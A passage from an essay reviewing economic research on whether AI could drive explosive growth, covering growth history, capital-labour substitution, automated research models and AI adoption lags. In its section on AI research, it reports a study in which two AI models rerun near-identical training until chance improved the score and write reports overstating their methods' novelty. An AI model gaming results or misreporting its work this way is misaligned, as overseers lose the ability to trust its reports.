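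In the second paper, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek argue that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still did all the research. They are less sure what automating research alone would do. They revised the paper in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026.

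Trammell and Korinek don't give a probability for any scenario in either version of their paper, so it is a mistake to cite them as forecasting a growth explosion. But in the revision they do say that rapid growth will likely arrive at some point and could come within decades or even years.

### Steady growth and the acceleration before it

The best evidence against them is that growth has been steady. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that output per person in industrial countries grew at a roughly constant rate, and that workers received a roughly constant share of output. These "Kaldor facts" have held up well. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) puts growth per person in the leading economies at about 2% a year for some 150 years, with no sign of acceleration.

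Over a longer period, growth has accelerated. In the series Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took over six thousand years, and the second about five hundred.

In their 2020 review, Trammell and Korinek argue from this history that anyone who dismisses a further acceleration needs a compelling theoretical reason to believe that the long trend has stopped for good. They don't find one, because economists' own models contain many mechanisms that could restart it. They say these mechanisms get little attention because growth economists usually keep only the models in which long-run growth is constant. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, for instance, set aside a case in which machines easily replace researchers, partly because it produces explosive growth. If economists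 choose models because they produce steady growth, those models are poor evidence that growth will stay steady.

This is a good answer to someone who rules out acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration is likely. That depends on why growth rose in the past and whether the same cause could operate again.

The explanation that best supports Trammell and Korinek's view comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. More people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output. For most of history, more output meant more food and so more people. This loop accelerates because everyone can use the same idea at once. If a society doubles its workers and tools, it can double its output with the ideas it already has, and if its ideas also improve, output more than doubles.

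The loop broke in rich countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, so Kremer's mechanism can account for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. If machines could do what people do, an economy could again turn output into workers. Korinek says in slides from 2026 that land was the bottleneck in the agricultural age and labour is the bottleneck in the industrial age, but that AI would make labour reproducible.

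Kremer offers evidence for this account from five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. But advantages other than population could produce the same order. Davidson notes that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

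Estimates of world output going back to 5000 BCE are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps. Ben Garfinkel argues for a single, gradual rise in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution, and most papers on very long-run growth stress a transition of that kind. David Roodman fitted a smooth curve to the whole series, which reaches infinite output by 2047 if extended forward. Growth was faster than his curve implied during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower since 1960.

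Davidson blames the curve's recent misses on falling birth rates, and says we should not trust such curves unless AI can replace workers. This is reasonable, but it makes the curve of little use as a forecast, because we would first need to know whether and when AI will replace workers.

The jump theory also allows for another acceleration. To rule one out, its supporters would have to explain why farming and industry each raised growth but nothing else ever will. But two jumps in about ten thousand years suggest odds of only about one in fifty in any century, before considering anything specific to AI.

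Trammell and Korinek seem to have moved to an argument that is easier to defend. In 2020 they cited long-run forecasts by Roodman and by the economist Robin Hanson, but conceded that some of the models behind such forecasts lacked economic foundations. In the revision, the opening argument relies only on the Industrial Revolution, which "unambiguously" raised growth, and they conclude that "we have no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again". Doubts about ancient data don't weaken that claim, but it is a modest one.

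### What changes when machines can replace workers

Most of the case for faster growth therefore rests on economic theory. The central quantity is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily one can replace the other. Capital and labour are gross complements if the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. Trammell and Korinek judge that it is no higher than one today, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States.

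An example shows why the value matters so much. In an economy where machines and workers each receive half of all income, the number of machines rises to 100 times its original level while other inputs and technology stay the same. A standard production function from the 2020 review gives the following results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output multiplies by | Labour share becomes | Wages multiply by |
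|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 9% | 5.5 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50 | 1% | 1.0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times as many machines only doubles output, and adding more would barely raise it further because there aren't enough people to run them. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops until nobody is left to use them. Growth then has to come from technology that makes workers more productive, which is how rich countries have grown since the Industrial Revolution.

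Trammell and Korinek explain the opposite case with perfect substitutes:

Y = A × K + B × L

Y is yearly output, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. A is what one machine produces in a year, and B is what one worker produces. If people invest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then:

growth of K = s × (Y ÷ K) − d

When labour is a bottleneck, output per machine (Y ÷ K) falls as machines accumulate, until investment only replaces the machines that wear out. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, Y ÷ K never falls below A. Once machines do most of the work, their number grows at about s × A − d a year, and output grows with it. This rate doesn't depend on the number of workers, so capital can sustain growth by itself even if technology doesn't improve.

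If A also rises, growth accelerates. Suppose people invest 25% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and A starts at 0.4 and grows by 2% a year. Output at first grows by 25% × 0.4 − 5% + 2%, or 7% a year. After 35 years, A has doubled and output grows by 17% a year, and after 70 years by 37%. This is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises roughly exponentially.

TFP in this economy grows by only 2% a year throughout, about the American rate between 1948 and 1973. Output growth rises from 7% to 37% because people keep building machines, and growth accounting attributes most of that growth to capital. Automated production could therefore end slow output growth without TFP growing faster than its postwar rate.

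Capital can drive growth even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution between them stays above one. Whether substitution is perfect mainly affects wages, which rise quickly when it is imperfect because some work is still done better with people.

Hanson pointed out that rising wages will eventually make it worth buying any machine that can do a worker's job, even if its cost never falls. This is why Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth at some point even if progress in AI disappoints. But that could take a long time. If a robot costs $500,000 a year and replaces a worker who earns $60,000, and wages grow by 2% a year, firms will start buying it in just over a century. For this to happen soon, machines would have to become cheaper.

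### When something stays scarce

The usual objection is that nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek accept this and add land to the model, as Hanson had done. Let α be the share of income that goes to capital after automation, with the rest going to land. Land doesn't grow, so:

growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital

In the long run capital grows as fast as output, which gives:

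growth of output = growth of TFP ÷ (1 − α)

This is Solow's old result with land in place of labour. Today capital's share is about one third, so 1% TFP growth gives 1.5% growth in output per worker. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If machines took over labour's share as well, capital would receive 95%, and the same TFP growth would give output growth of 20%. Growth would no longer keep accelerating, but it would be 13 times as fast. In Hanson's own version, the productivity of capital doubles every two years, and output growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% once robots become cheap enough to use.

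The result depends heavily on the share of whatever stays scarce. Growth is 10% if that share is 10%, but 5% if it is 20%. A share that is low today may also rise. If resources are gross complements to everything else, their share will rise as machines become plentiful, until resources are almost the only limit on output.

Trammell and Korinek answer that this limit is far off. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth, and the resource share isn't noticeably rising. Erdil and Besiroglu see less room for expansion, estimating that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land somewhat under a hundredfold. Even a hundredfold expansion would allow 17 years of growth at 30% a year. These limits would make fast growth temporary, as the 2020 review says, but would not prevent it.

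The objection is stronger if growth is fast. Trammell and Korinek note that economists usually find resources hard to replace in the short run and easier to replace in the long run. In an economy that doubles every few years, suppliers would have little time to find substitutes, so the less favourable short-run estimates may apply.

### How fast can machines build machines?

The 20% figure is the long-run growth rate, and growth can take a very long time to reach it. Suppose $1 of automated capital at first produces 33 cents of output a year, people invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. With TFP growth of 1% and a land share of 5%, output would at first grow by about 4% a year, and the growth rate would take about 80 years to reach 10%. If people invested 56% of output instead, growth would be about 14% from the start. Over the next few decades, growth depends more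 on the investment rate and the productivity of machines than on the long-run formula.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) explains how a widely used estimate depends on how much each dollar of capital produces and what share of output people invest. Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated that a fully automated economy would grow by 18% a year. They assumed that $1 of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and that 10% of capital wears out annually. In their model, people choose to invest 56% of output, so growth is 56% × 0.5 − 10% = 18%. If people invested only 25%, the same machines would give growth of 2.5%, barely faster than today.

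For growth to keep accelerating, people would have to invest heavily. Trammell and Korinek argue that if A keeps rising, the return on saving rises with it, and at some point even impatient people will put off spending. They show that saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth accelerating, unless people become less and less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. This result applies only to the very long run, so saving could still hold back growth in the first decades. Automation would also move income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But if the owners are mostly retired people living off their wealth, saving could fall.

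The productivity of machines is even harder to estimate. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of what a fully automated capital stock would produce, since that stock would have to include robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. This seems to be the largest gap in the case for very fast growth. In theory, growth will take off if machines can reproduce quickly, but nobody knows how quickly they can.

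Erdil and Besiroglu try to get around the gap by estimating the cost of an AI worker from the computing power of the human brain. With a middling estimate of that power, the hardware and electricity for one AI worker would cost $15,000. In their model, growth above 30% a year (their definition of explosive growth, and Davidson's) then requires people to invest only 20% of output. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, which is within the range of published estimates, people would have to invest their entire output. The price of computing hardware was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years. The larger problem is that the calculation leaves out robots, and a welding robot costs around $100,000.

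They also argue from precedent. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by around 15% in its best years, so reaching 30% with AI's help would only require doubling China's best rate. But China was adopting methods that richer countries had already developed, while a fully automated economy would have to invent its own. Davidson adds that some businesses grow by 30% a year and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. Bacteria show that fast self-replication is physically possible, but an expanding economy also needs planning permission and materials such as copper, and copper mines take years to open.

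Governments could also slow growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from automation would be so large and because training AI keeps getting cheaper, which makes limits harder to enforce. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers defeated both bans. This is evidence that it is hard to keep a technology from other countries, but much weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict one at home, for instance by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Davidson makes the stronger argument that only one country would need to allow explosive growth. A country with a tenth of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would make up half the world economy in under ten years.

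### From a possibility to a probability

Unlike Trammell and Korinek, who decline to give odds of explosive growth, Davidson and the pair of Erdil and Besiroglu do estimate them. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He gave sufficiently advanced AI more than a 30% chance of arriving in time, and more than a one in three chance of then causing explosive growth. Progress in AI since then makes the 30% estimate look low, but it has done little to settle how likely such AI would be to cause explosive growth.

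Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They examine nine counterarguments and judge that most are individually unlikely to block explosive growth. Even so, if each independently had a 10% chance of blocking it, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. They warn against combining the risks this way, because several of the objections depend on the same unknown, which is how badly a few unautomated tasks would hold back the rest. The combined risk is therefore lower than this calculation suggests, but how much lower is a matter of judgement.

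Economists outside this debate have been far more cautious. In the survey Davidson found most useful, the experts' average forecast for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. The survey included twentieth-century data but didn't mention AI or the longer history, so the experts may never have considered explosive growth. Their answers are weak evidence against it, but they show how unusual it is to give it an even chance.

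Korinek also allows for much smaller effects in the near term. In the modest scenario he and his colleagues model, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

### What calm data can and cannot tell us

Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that the economy shows no sign of an approaching growth explosion. Growth isn't rising, and machines and workers are still complements. But they argue that this evidence can't rule out an imminent change, because under the theory an explosion would come with little warning.

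That is true, but if a theory predicts calm before a takeoff, calm data can neither refute nor support it. Calm should still lower the estimated chance of a takeoff, unless warning signs are impossible. Suppose someone gives a takeoff within a few years a 10% chance and thinks visible signs would come first half the time. If no signs appear, that person should lower the estimate to about 5%. If they expected signs to come first only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. How much calm data matter therefore depends on how sudden one expects the change to be, which is in dispute. In 2021, Davidson took much the same evidence as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within a couple of decades.

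Trammell and Korinek make their remark about a takeoff that begins in research, where AI might improve itself for some time before the rest of the economy changed. It is much less convincing for automated production. Machines that build machines need factories, metal and electricity, so investment and capital's share of income should rise, and the makers of robots and computing equipment should grow unusually fast, well before total output takes off. The production case can therefore be tested. One of the two economists has begun to examine the supply chains for robots and computers, and the revised paper reports little evidence so far that such a takeoff is under way.

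A takeoff might also fail to appear in the statistics. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that statisticians calculate real growth as an average of the growth rates of each good, weighted by what people spend on it. He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. People are better off, since they have as much food as before and music too. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%.

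Better surveys wouldn't fix this, because the statisticians in the example have measured everything correctly. TFP has the same weakness because it is calculated from real output. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. Forecasts of explosive growth would be easier to test if they also included physical quantities, such as electricity generation and robot production.

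## Automated research and the condition for runaway growth

AI that makes existing work cheaper raises the level of TFP once. A lasting reversal of the slowdown would need research to keep producing new methods and products. A single discovery can raise output throughout the economy, and later discoveries can build on it. If AI could do research, it might therefore raise the growth rate of TFP permanently.

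Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked in 2019 whether automated research could cause a "singularity", in which growth becomes unbounded within a finite time. Economists have since narrowed the question to two opposing effects of better technology. It provides resources for more automated research, but it also leaves harder problems to solve. Growth becomes hyperbolic if the first effect outweighs the second.

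AI may also automate research earlier than many other kinds of work. Past automation mostly replaced low-skilled labour, but Trammell and Korinek cite a study that sorted jobs into 11 groups and found scientists and researchers the most exposed to language models.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as TFP growth divided by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. By this estimate, the number of American researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early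 1970s.

Charles Jones had already put this idea into an equation in 1995, in what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model:

growth of A = c × L^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, which we treat here as the level of TFP. L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then once the level of technology has doubled, the same number of researchers make it grow half as fast.

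For growth to stay constant, the top of the fraction must grow as fast as the bottom. L^λ grows λ times as fast as L, and A^β grows β times as fast as A, so:

steady growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of L

Bloom and his colleagues' data imply that λ/β is about one third, so research effort must grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%. Rich countries increased research effort partly by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise forever. In the long run the number of researchers grows no faster than the population, so technology grows a third as fast as the population. If the population grows by 0.5% a year, technology grows by less than 0.2%, well below even the slow TFP growth of 2004–16. If the model is right, the slowdown will get worse unless there is another source of growth in research effort.

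### Automating research alone

Suppose machines take over research, but people still do most of the work of producing goods. Research effort then depends on the stock of capital, which grows in line with output. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, output is proportional to A × L, where L now stands for the number of workers. Putting A × L in place of L in the first equation gives:

growth of A = c × L^λ ÷ A^(β − λ)

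steady growth of A = λ ÷ (β − λ) × growth of L

At λ/β = 1/3, steady growth rises from one third of population growth to one half because improvements in technology feed back into research. When technology improves by 1%, output and capital also rise by 1%, and the extra research eventually improves technology by a further third of 1%. That improvement leads to another ninth of 1%, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. Each round is smaller than the last, but if λ were larger than β, each would be bigger and growth would run away.

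So if the past ratio holds, automating research alone would do little for growth in the very long run. With a constant population, growth would still fall to zero, but it could surge first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The combined computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years, and at that rate it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years.

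If research effort rises to 100 times what it would otherwise have been and stays there, technology eventually becomes 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, times as advanced as it would have been, leaving aside any further feedback. The ratio of λ to β determines this final gain, but the speed depends on their separate values. If technology had been growing by 1% a year, then after ten years it would be about three times as advanced as it would otherwise have been with λ at 1 and β at 3, but only 21% more advanced with λ at 1/4 and β at 3/4. Bloom and his colleagues could estimate the ratio but not the two exponents separately, so the historical record is consistent with both cases. Even the slower case would add nearly twice as much to TFP in a decade as the American revival did.

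The surge might also have a lasting effect if automated researchers speed up the invention of machines that do all other work, because automated production can sustain fast growth by itself.

### When the feedback is strong enough

The calculation so far assumed that output rises one for one with technology. In Solow's model it rises by more, because better technology also induces investment. Capital's exponent in production, α, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises both output and capital by 1 ÷ (1 − α) per cent.

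That extra capital pays for research. A 1% improvement in technology therefore speeds up research by λ ÷ (1 − α) per cent, while harder problems slow it down by β per cent. Growth is hyperbolic if:

λ ÷ (1 − α) > β, or equivalently α > 1 − λ/β

If λ/β is 1/3, runaway growth requires α to exceed two thirds. The usual estimate of α is capital's share of income, which is now between about a third and 40%. Machines would therefore have to take over roughly half of what labour now contributes to production, as well as all research.

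The condition is much easier to meet if λ/β is 3/5, as the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate. In that case, α needs to exceed only 0.4, the top of the range of estimates for the present economy. Ekerdt and Wu argue that as research took in a larger share of the population, the average researcher became less able. If so, some of the measured fall in research productivity came from less able researchers rather than harder problems. AI developers could avoid this decline in ability by running many copies of their best model.

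The table below applies the same reasoning to an economy with α of one third and population growth of 1% a year.

| λ/β | Steady TFP growth, human researchers | Steady TFP growth, automated research | α needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.67% | above 0.67 |
| 3/5 | 0.6% | 6% | above 0.40 |
| 1 | 1% | hyperbolic | any value above 0 |

(The first row's 0.67% is higher than the figure above, half of population growth, because it includes the extra investment.) Near the threshold, a small difference in λ/β has a very large effect. In the middle row, each round of feedback is 90% as large as the one before, so the rounds add up to ten times the original improvement. Estimates of λ/β are far too imprecise to determine which row applies.

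These figures also hold only if machines can replace researchers completely. If people still did half the research work, capital's exponent in research would be only half of λ, and runaway growth in the 3/5 case would require α above 0.7.

Growth that feeds on itself would reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose, for example, that technology takes 20 years to double, and each doubling raises its growth rate by about 41%. The next four doublings take about 14, 10, 7 and 5 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 68 years. A real economy could follow the early part of this curve, but not all of it.

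### Why chips and software may be different

The ratio varies widely between industries within the economy. Chip efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months for decades, while the number of researchers working on chips grew only about a fifth as fast. Trammell and Korinek note that this implies a ratio of about 5, if chipmakers gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. In software, the computing power needed for a given AI ability has roughly halved each year, and the number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than this gain in efficiency, which implies a ratio above 1. On these figures, AI that improved its own software could keep expanding the effective research workforce without any new chips.

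The software estimate depends heavily on how we measure research effort. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. If software efficiency doubles every 12 months while the stock of chips doubles every 10, efficiency doubles about 0.83 times for each doubling of chips. Because this ratio is below 1, software progress would slow if the number of chips stopped growing. The total stock is a crude measure of the chips researchers used for experiments, but the calculation shows that the case for runaway software progress depends on measuring research effort by the number of researchers alone.

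Automated research may also be more productive than the historical ratio suggests. Increasing human effort adds separate brains that exchange information slowly through speech and writing, whereas more computing power can make a single system larger, so λ may be higher for machines. Ajay Agrawal and his co-authors suggest that β may be lower. If discoveries come from combining existing ideas, they may be getting harder for people to make partly because nobody can hold enough ideas in mind at once, which would be less of a problem for a large AI model.

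### What could keep research slow

Some research has to happen in sequence. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many people analyse it, and the design of the next trial may depend on the result. If most research is like this, growth has a ceiling that it can approach but never pass as researchers are added. This could explain why growth has not sped up despite far more researchers, even if ideas had not become harder to find. Automated research would then raise growth towards the ceiling but not past it.

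The ceiling could rise as technology improves, for instance if simulations replaced slow experiments, but Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about how much. This seems the most serious doubt about automated research, because the evidence for falling research productivity fits equally well whether or not speeding up is possible.

Researchers may also need information that only ordinary economic activity produces. AI developers made rapid progress partly by learning from text already on the internet. To go much further, they may have to collect what people learn on the job. A billion virtual researchers could not improve surgery without records of operations, and the number of operations doesn't rise with computing power. In that case, the pace of research would depend on the size of the economy, and software progress could not accelerate independently of the rest of the economy.

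Faster research could also make each discovery less profitable. Suppose an invention costs $50 million and earns $10 million a year until a better one replaces it. Private firms would not finance it if they expected a replacement within five years, because they would not recover the cost. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, AI lowers growth because it speeds up one of two stages of development, which shortens the period in which firms can profit from the other.

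This limit is less convincing than the other two if AI also makes research much cheaper. If the invention cost $5 million, it would pay for itself in six months. Governments can also fund research that no firm would.

### From one industry to the whole economy

A high ratio in chips or software does not mean that growth will take off everywhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model of several research sectors that help one another. The paper uses "explosive" to mean any super-exponential growth.

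In their model, progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if these two feedbacks together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

To illustrate the first kind with invented numbers, suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software and 0.5% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. Neither industry would have runaway growth on its own, because each round of improvement would be only 0.6 times as large as the last. But when both improve by 1%, each gains a further 1.1%, and the rounds keep growing. Estimates for a single industry can therefore understate how likely a takeoff is.

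Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Almost everyone outside software could therefore still be doing their old job when runaway growth began. They find that bottlenecks do not change the result as long as AI automates further tasks fast enough.

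The six-year estimate assumes that software research is fully automated, so it is not a forecast for 2032. Recent AI progress also reflects both researchers' work and a rapid expansion in computing power. If the model attributes to researchers gains that came from extra chips, six years is too short. By contrast, in the scenarios that Korinek published with other colleagues in 2026, AI's effect on research adds well under 1% to TFP by 2030. The two results are compatible only because these scenarios do not start from an automated research sector.

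In *The Third Great Transition*, Galor (2026), known for a single model that explains both the long stagnation before the Industrial Revolution and the growth after it, argues that AI could bring a change as large as the arrival of farming or industry. He also offers a reason why this change would not show up beforehand in productivity statistics. In his model, improvements in AI bring diminishing returns relative to the technological frontier, so AI and technology end up growing at the same rate and productivity growth stays stable. But AI's absolute ability keeps rising. Once it crosses a threshold, AI can innovate without people, and the economy moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to perpetual acceleration.

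Galor calls the build-up to this change "inexorable", but a theoretical model can't justify a claim that strong. The change depends on whether AI's ability keeps rising and whether the threshold is within reach. Stable productivity growth doesn't support his view over Gordon's, since both predict it. They differ on whether AI is learning to do research by itself.

### How much research AI could do in late 2026

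In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI already produces important new results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes two of them in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations need a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs come with versions for the proof-checking program Lean. On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

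These results make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But mathematics avoids most of the obstacles to automated research. It needs no laboratory or patients, software can check many proofs, and a developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems at once. A great result also doesn't necessarily raise TFP. For the network problem, Bernard Chazelle published a method in 2000 whose running time grows only slightly faster with the size of the network than the new method's, so few businesses would notice the difference.

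AI research itself is a more direct test of the feedback loop. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and interpret the results.

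Adjusted for slower training, Sol's improvement was 15% of the human method's, and Sol apparently achieved it by reusing methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that overstated how new and useful their methods were. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it. Two newer models, which had probably seen the published method during training, still fell short of it.

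This is a single, demanding task. The human method was published because it worked, and most human teams with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. AI did much better on a task with a clearer target. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked models to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, starting from 3,290. Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record of 2,600. However, none of the models found a fundamentally new method. They combined techniques similar to published ones.

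Much of the progress in AI comes from this kind of incremental work, so AI can speed up research well before it can do the whole job. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of this from inside a leading company. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

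The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the test scores, the pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and it was only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Still, this kind of study is more useful than a benchmark for judging the feedback loop, because it measures how fast the company's models were improving.

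If λ is 0.5, a one-time fourfold increase in research effort would double the pace of progress, which would then slow again as problems got harder. A doubled pace is therefore not enough to show runaway growth, which requires the better models to speed up research further, by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over that period. We should therefore learn much more about λ/β in AI research from another year of the same measurements than we can from the historical estimates.

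Better AI models would still have to change how hospitals, builders and shops work before they raised TFP much. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. But they think economic growth in advanced countries is extremely unlikely to exceed 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable expectation. They expect the economy to respond with long lags, as David argued it did to electricity.

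## Whether AI's gains will arrive faster than electricity's, and how long they would last

Factory productivity surged 38 years after the first commercial power stations opened. AI has spread much faster than electric motors did at first, but most people and firms still use it lightly, and few firms have redesigned their work around it. If AI repeats only the parts of electricity's delay that still apply, TFP growth would probably speed up noticeably in the 2030s. How long the faster growth lasted would depend mostly on whether AI kept making research more productive.

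### Where the time goes

Before a technology can raise national productivity, someone must turn the invention into a product, people must start using it widely, and firms must reorganise around it. The gains must then grow large enough to stand out in the statistics. The table compares these stages for electricity and generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images).

| Stage | Electric power in American factories | Generative AI |
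|---|---|---|
| Invention to first use | 50 years, from Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction (1831) to the first commercial power stations (1881) | 5 years, from the transformer, the design behind current language models (2017), to ChatGPT (2022) |
| First use to wide use | 38 years, until motors supplied half of factories' power (1919) | Under 4 years to reach 45% of workers, though for a small share of their hours |
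| Wide use to reorganised work | Much of the 1920s | Barely begun |
| Reorganised work to national statistics | Very short, because the gains were large | Unknown |

AI's lead in the first row depends on the starting date. Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s, and counting from then, AI took longer than electricity to reach the market. Its lead in the second row is harder to dispute.

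The last stage gets little attention, but it can be the longest. Suppose TFP growth typically strays from its trend by one percentage point a year. Its average over n years then has a typical error of 1 ÷ √n points. If we want a rise in growth to be at least twice that error before we believe it, we need:

years of data = (2 ÷ rise in growth)²

A rise of one percentage point in annual TFP growth takes four years to confirm, and a rise of half a point takes 16. Faster adoption shortens this delay only if it also makes the yearly gain bigger. The productivity J-curve could lengthen the delay by hiding some of the gain.

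### Have lags been getting shorter?

Steam took longer than electricity to contribute much to growth. Crafts (2004) used growth accounting in *Steam as a general purpose technology* to estimate steam's contribution to British growth in the nineteenth century. He found that it contributed little before 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his engine, and had its largest effect about a century after the patent. Steam reached its potential only when high-pressure engines arrived after 1850. Part of the lag was therefore a wait for better engines, which factory owners could not have avoided by reorganising.

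Computers took about four decades to go from the first business machines to the productivity revival, roughly as long as electricity, so they don't continue the trend toward shorter delays. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares steam, electricity and information technology by their contributions to growth instead of by when growth sped up. It finds that information technology was already contributing a relatively large amount before 1995. But this measure includes capital deepening, so it doesn't show that TFP responded sooner.

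The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They inferred when each technology first arrived in a country from the pattern of growth in its use. On average, technologies arrived 45 years after their invention, though the lag varied very widely, and newer technologies arrived sooner. The lag shortened throughout the two centuries, so the internet can't have started the trend.

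The evidence that newer technologies arrive faster is fairly firm, though the data probably exaggerate the trend. The personal computer was invented in the early 1970s, so data that end in 2003 can't show a lag of more than about 30 years between its invention and its adoption, while the lag for steamships could exceed a century. The data are also less likely to include recent inventions that spread slowly.

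It is much weaker evidence about productivity. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but falling behind in how intensively people used them, so early arrival evidently doesn't guarantee heavy use. We have only three good cases of the lag that matters here, from first use to faster productivity growth, and in two of them it was about the same length.

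### How many people and firms use AI

At the end of 2025, one survey found that 18% of US businesses used AI, another that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and a third that 78% of workers had an employer that used AI in some way. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, explains that the figures differ because the surveys measured different things. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers.

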